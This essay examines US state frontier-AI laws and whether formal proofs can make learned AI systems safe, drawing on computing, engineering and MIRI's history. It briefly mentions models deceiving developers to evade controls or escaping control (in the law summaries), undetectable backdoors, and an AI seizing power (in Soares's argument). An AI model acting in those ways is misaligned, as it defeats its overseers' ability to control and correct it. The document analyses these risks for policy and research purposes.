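*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), the full text of the Californian law, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert help with certain weapons, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful supervision, or a model that escapes control. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce such risks. Before or when they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessments, the results and the part outside evaluators played. They have 15 days to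 report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger.

New York's requirements are nearly the same, but the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Both laws count it as an incident if a model deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but not if this happens in a test designed to provoke it. Both also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A developer who announced that a model was "provably safe" would therefore have to be careful that the claim matched what it had proved.

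None of the three laws sets a numerical limit on risk. Aviation regulators made a similar choice about software. Littlewood and Strigini quote an industry standard from the 1980s that set no numerical requirement for software errors, on the grounds that no available method could estimate their probability with enough confidence. It gave guidance on good practice and documentation instead, which Littlewood and Strigini thought fell far short of the assurance that airliners needed. But a numerical limit would be of little use to a regulator if nobody could show that a developer had met it, and there is still no way to show this for a whole language model.

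Illinois goes furthest. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, the law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and provide any materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of their published documents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

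The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has complied with the law's framework requirements, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. That is a narrower question than whether the model is safe. British investigators found the same problem after the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999. A former railway inspector, in evidence quoted by Haddon-Cave, said that auditors had tended to "chase paper trails" rather than check what was happening on the ground, and had seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

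## Arguments from history among alignment researchers

Developers rely heavily on tests because theory explains little about how a trained network will behave. Some alignment researchers doubt that this will change, citing the history of machine learning.

### Woodside's inference and Rogers's reply

In 2022 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Thomas Woodside published a series of essays on what they called pragmatic AI safety. They wrote that researchers treated computer vision as applied mathematics for many years, using geometry and probabilistic models, without solving it. Deep learning then did far better with large amounts of data and computing power. They argued that someone who wants to build a robot that delivers mail should not start with differential geometry.

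Hendrycks and Woodside thought theories of deep learning were weak partly because the findings they had to explain were fragile. For example, networks that predict pixels once did noticeably better when training penalised the size of each error rather than its square, but the advantage later disappeared. Even in hindsight, nobody could fully explain why some standard components help. The main exception they allowed was the empirical observation that bigger transformers consistently perform better.

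Woodside applied this to safety in a later comment, which Hendrycks had not reviewed. Mathematical theory had largely failed to make deep learning more capable, so he thought it was unlikely to make deep learning safe either. He agreed that usable theory would be "a lot more ironclad" than trial and error if anyone could produce it. He also accepted that people who are sure trial and error can never make AI safe should work on theory despite its poor record. The dispute therefore depends on both the prospects for theory and how safe ordinary engineering can make a system.

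Morgan Rogers replied that Woodside had confused the goals of capability and safety. Rogers argued that theory shaped machine learning for decades, and that automated learning replaced it because the results were more capable. A theoretical approach to safety might therefore require sacrificing some capability. Rogers thought this acceptable, just as it is acceptable for privacy rules to limit the data available to a learning system.

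Privacy is a better example than Rogers's brief remark suggests, because it has a mathematical theory that applies to trained networks. A training method M has a property called differential privacy if, for any two sets of data D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

Under differential privacy with ε = 0.1, adding one patient's record to the training data makes any given result of training at most about 11% more likely. To achieve this, developers limit each record's influence on every training step and add random noise. The proof covers the training procedure, so nobody has to analyse the finished weights. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, trained under a slightly looser version of this guarantee. Google reported that it was about as useful as ordinary models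 from roughly five years earlier. The example shows that researchers can prove something worthwhile about a language model, although in this case the training method made the model considerably less capable.

Rogers also wrote that researchers often work out attacks on image classifiers in theory before they occur in any real system. The record is mixed. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that undetectable backdoors were possible before anyone had reported one in use, but Szegedy and colleagues found their misleading photographs by experiment.

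### The alchemy exchange

Five years before Woodside's comment, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht complained that machine-learning researchers understood too little about their own methods. They were receiving an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for a paper they had written ten years earlier. In the award lecture, Rahimi compared the field to alchemy because its methods often worked without anyone knowing why. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* quotes him as saying that alchemy is fine for photo-sharing services, but that AI had become too important to society for that approach.

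In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun wrote that the attitude in Rahimi's talk had earlier led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years in favor of methods with proofs of convergence, although the networks worked. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light because the light is better there.

This is a fair account of how a preference for proof can limit capability, but those proofs had little to do with safety. Researchers liked methods whose error function is shaped like a single bowl, because steps downhill then lead to the lowest error the method can reach on its training examples. A spam filter trained this way may still let through a message with "lottery" misspelt. The field gave up capability for guarantees about training, so the episode doesn't show how much capability it would have to give up for guarantees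 about behaviour, or whether anyone could obtain them.

In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi called the problem one of teaching and asked for "simple experiments, simple theorems" that would help newcomers, not for theory for its own sake. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Rahimi and Recht (2017) wrote that by rigour they mostly meant better experiments, and gave examples in which adding the same numbers in a different order led training to a very different solution. They wanted the field to test its explanations, as Cohen had wanted in 1991, so it is misleading to present the exchange with LeCun as neats against scruffies.

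Batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the numbers passing between a network's layers, works very well, and its inventors suggested a reason. In a critique of machine-learning scholarship, Jacob Steinhardt and a colleague pointed out that other researchers had repeated this speculation as fact, although later work suggested that it might be wrong. Steinhardt admitted to having made the same kind of mistake. If a technique can keep performing well while experts are wrong for years about why it works, good performance is weak evidence that experts understand a system.

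Cryptography is a counterexample to LeCun's list. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) agreed with much of LeCun's answer but compared cryptography, before it had a modern theory, to alchemy. People had long judged a cipher by whether anyone had broken it. They called the Vigenère cipher indecipherable for centuries, until Friedrich Kasiski published a general attack in 1863.

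In 1949 Claude Shannon published a proof that one kind of cipher reveals nothing about a message except its length. Suppose that two people share the result of a secret coin toss, k, which is 0 or 1. To send a single secret digit m, also 0 or 1, one of them transmits

m + k, or 0 if the sum is 2

If a secret coin toss decides whether to flip a binary digit m, an eavesdropper is equally likely to see 0 or 1, whatever m is. The proof covers every eavesdropper, however clever, without describing any of them. It assumes that the coin is fair and that nobody else saw the toss, and each toss can protect only one digit. Later cryptographers overcame the one-digit limit by assuming that certain mathematical problems are too hard for an attacker to solve. Theory changed cryptography because cryptographers faced opponents and could design ciphers to suit the proofs.

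### Steam engines and aeroplanes

LeCun wrote that criticising deep learning for its lack of theory was like criticising James Watt for not being Sadi Carnot, who founded thermodynamics in 1824. The steam engine did come before the theory, but its users suffered from the delay. *Why programs fail and get hacked* (2005) quotes the historian Richard Hills on a high-pressure boiler that exploded at Greenwich on 8 September 1803. The boy trained to run the engine had gone to catch eels, and a labourer stopped it without releasing the safety valve. Richard Trevithick, the engine's designer, responded by fitting later engines with two safety valves, only one of which the operator could adjust.

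Carnot's theory concerned how much work an engine can get from heat, but boilers burst because of corrosion, weak iron, low water and careless operators, so the theory didn't stop the explosions. *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* points to experiments on boilers at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia and to American steamboat laws of 1838 and 1852. The 1852 law strengthened boiler inspection and required engineers to have licences. Even so, in 1865, 41 years after Carnot published his theory, the steamboat *Sultana* exploded and killed more than 1,000 people.

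The history of the steam engine is a problem for the succession reading. Theory did follow the working engine, but it was a theory of efficiency. Boiler safety depended more on experiments, inspection and better equipment. A future theory of deep learning might likewise explain why large networks learn so well without identifying which of their actions will cause harm.

The aeroplane supports LeCun's order of events but had a different safety history. Orville and Wilbur Wright flew under power in December 1903, well before Ludwig Prandtl published a workable theory of wings in about 1918, but they had already learned to steer using gliders. According to a comment on *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), an essay by the alignment researcher Nate Soares, the brothers had the world's most accurate aerodynamic data by early 1902, and their glider of that year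 was the first aircraft with active control of roll, pitch and yaw.

The commenter offered this as a reply to people who say that the Wrights solved control before they worked on capability. The Wrights in fact improved both together, because they needed a glider that flew well enough to practise steering, and they relied on measurements rather than a finished theory. Alignment researchers can take some encouragement from this, but a glider pilot can practise close to the ground, while a developer may have no equally safe way to practise with a very capable AI.

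Theory did not make aircraft perfectly safe either. In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, Downer (2010) used the 1988 Aloha Airlines flight on which a Boeing 737 lost part of its fuselage in the air to challenge the idea that every failure results from an error somebody could in principle have foreseen. If he is right, some gaps in a world model will remain even in a mature engineering field.

### MIRI's formal programme

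The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, is the closest thing alignment research has to a neat programme that was pursued to its end. MIRI began in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, and turned to the dangers of such AI around 2003. From 2013 it concentrated on Agent Foundations, the mathematics of how an ideal agent should reason and choose. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, set out the agenda, which covered realistic world models, decision theory, logical uncertainty, and how an agent can trust a more intelligent successor.

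MIRI chose to work on problems that nobody could solve "even if the challenge were far simpler", for instance with unlimited computing power and a very simple goal. This is a sensible way to find gaps in understanding, but it puts off the question of whether a solution will apply to the systems companies build.

The programme's best-known result was logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016. In ordinary probability theory, every provable statement has probability 1, even if nobody has found the proof. Logical induction instead treats probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and the prices must be set so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

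Take statements of the form "digit number n of π is 7", where n is too large for anyone to work out the digit in time. Suppose that a tenth of them are true, with no pattern a fast trader could spot. If the market kept pricing them at 30 cents, a trader could sell a share in each, collect 30 cents and pay out 10 cents on average:

$0.30 − $0.10 = $0.20 profit per share

The profits would otherwise grow without limit, so the prices have to settle near 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can produce such prices and that its beliefs become consistent in the limit.

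This partly provides the account of belief that Birnbaum wanted in 1991, in which coherence comes in degrees. But the program is far too slow for practical use, and the theorem describes an ideal reasoner, so it doesn't help anyone predict what a trained network will do.

In 2017 MIRI shifted most of its effort to a new, largely private programme that included a good deal of engineering. The part that most interested Soares, then MIRI's executive director, was a search for foundations for AI that did not rely on gradient descent. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), he wrote that this project had "largely failed". He did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory, though he still had some hope for the theory. His statement was about the 2017 programme, though people sometimes wrongly cite it as MIRI's verdict on Agent Foundations.

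In June 2024, MIRI parted ways with its Agent Foundations team, whose members planned to continue as independent researchers (MIRI, 2024). Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had become pessimistic about getting significant results in time because AI was advancing so quickly. By December 2025, MIRI described its main work as raising an alarm about superintelligence, through a bestselling book by the two men and proposals for an international agreement, though it still supported a small amount of technical alignment research (MIRI, 2025). It expected to spend about $7.1 million that year, nearly as much as in 2020, so a shortage of money does not explain the change.

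MIRI's record is good evidence that formal research can be too slow to matter. It is weaker evidence that such research can't succeed, because MIRI mostly gave lack of time as its reason for changing course, and Soares could not identify the cause of the 2020 failure. ARIA also changed course because AI was advancing quickly, but it put more money into tools for proof. MIRI had hoped mathematics would provide a new foundation for intelligent agents, which was close to the neats' original aim, while ARIA wanted to use it to check software.

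### Christiano and Soares

In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that researchers should prepare for "prosaic" AI, which companies might build from existing methods without learning anything fundamental about intelligence. He thought nobody would know how to align such a system, and that building it would not necessarily make alignment easier.

Christiano had a doctorate in learning theory before he ran OpenAI's language model alignment team (Filan 2021), so a dislike of theory does not explain his choice of existing methods. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, which uses heuristic explanations to try to build a mathematical account of trained networks. He and MIRI disagreed mainly about which systems the mathematics should describe, and the strongest systems of 2026 are trained networks, as he had expected. MIRI had considered that possibility too, and its *Using Machine Learning to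 Address AI Risk* presented a second agenda in 2016, on systems like those of the day.

Soares opened his 2023 essay by complaining that AI "used to be a science". Early researchers wanted a theory of how minds work, whereas most of their successors train enormous networks without trying to understand them. He accepted that the early researchers had failed, and he took Sutton's essay to show that the fastest route to powerful systems would probably continue to reveal little about how they work. But he considered the prospects for aligning smarter-than-human AI "quite dim" without a science of artificial minds.

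He gave three reasons. Research that helps people direct an AI probably also helps them make it more capable, and the gain in capability may come sooner. Regulators cannot tell real solutions from false ones without a mature theory to judge them by. And a theory tested only in the laboratory has to work the first time an AI has a real opportunity to seize power.

One commenter compared the opening complaint to saying that aerodynamics was a science until people built aeroplanes. A defender of the essay replied that engineers understand flight far better than anyone understands a language model. The commenter is right that a working system gives scientists something to study, and interpretability researchers now study working models. Soares's last reason is still a good one, but it also applies to proofs, because an untested world model has to be right the first time too.

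### Testing the argument premise by premise

The argument from the neats' defeat to the failure of provable alignment has roughly this form:

1. Formal methods lost to methods that researchers judged by results.
2. They lost because the systems and their surroundings were too complex to describe formally.
3. A proof that a learned system is safe needs a formal description of something at least as complex.
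4. So attempts to produce such proofs will probably fail.

Formal methods did lose as a way to build capable systems. But the performance trials did not test whether anyone could rule out failures, and during the same decades researchers proved properties of finished programs such as seL4 and CompCert. The neats also had to write their axioms by hand, and AI can now write many of the proofs that people once wrote. Finally, no opponent chose the test sentences or photographs, so the trials did not test the systems against deliberate attack.

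The explanation that the neats lost to complexity combines three difficulties. The first is that writing everything down took too much work, and proofs that are easier to produce reduce part of that work. The second is that nobody had an exact description of common sense, whereas anyone with a network's weights has an exact description of the network. The third is the number of cases to check, which is a serious obstacle for verifiers but was not why the neats failed.

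Adversaries make the comparison less favourable to proof. Nobody was trying to exploit McCarthy's axioms about driving to the airport, but a safety specification may face an attacker, or a system that training has pushed to find gaps in it. The specification therefore needs to be more complete than the axioms the neats could not finish. Adversaries also make proof more valuable, because testers can't sample attacks that an opponent hasn't yet devised.

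The premise about equal complexity is the weakest, because a safety requirement doesn't always need an accurate prediction. In the Yale shooting problem, the logicians could not prove that the gun was still loaded after the wait. But someone who only wants to prevent a death can treat every gun as loaded and never point one at a person, which keeps the victim alive whether or not the gun is still loaded.

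Such caution causes few problems with guns, but an AI agent that treated every email as potentially harmful would never send one. The premise therefore fails for requirements that people can meet by being cautious, but is much stronger when the agent has to distinguish harmful actions from useful ones that look almost the same. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't remove this difficulty, because the checker still needs a definition of harm.

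Describing the world is the difficulty that has changed least since 1958. A language model can now draft thousands of facts about airports in the time one of Cyc's staff needed to write a few, but somebody still has to decide whether the list is adequate.

Soares used Newton's mechanics as an example of how even a very successful description can fail in new conditions. At the speed of a satellite in low orbit, about 8 kilometres a second, motion slows a clock by only about four parts in ten billion, so the error from using Newton's theory is negligible. At half the speed of light, a moving clock takes 15% longer to count each second. Tests at ordinary speeds would have shown almost no sign of this error.

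The historical argument applies most strongly to a requirement that an agent never manipulate its users, because that requirement can't avoid the problem. Much of the problem doesn't arise for requirements that concern only data and computation, such as differential privacy.

### How much one defeat can prove

Suppose we start with even odds that formal methods always fail on complex systems. If they do, the neats were bound to lose. If they don't, the neats might still have lost because writing knowledge by hand is slow, with a probability of, say, 80%. Once we learn that they lost, the probability that formal methods always fail becomes

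0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.56

The 80% is only a guess, but even 50% would raise the result to at most two-thirds. One defeat can't support a confident forecast if it was likely under either view.

The successes of learned methods in vision, speech and translation are weaker evidence than three independent cases would be, because cheaper computing and larger datasets helped in all three. Someone who started from cryptography, where theory replaced centuries of trial and error, could make the opposite forecast with equally little support.
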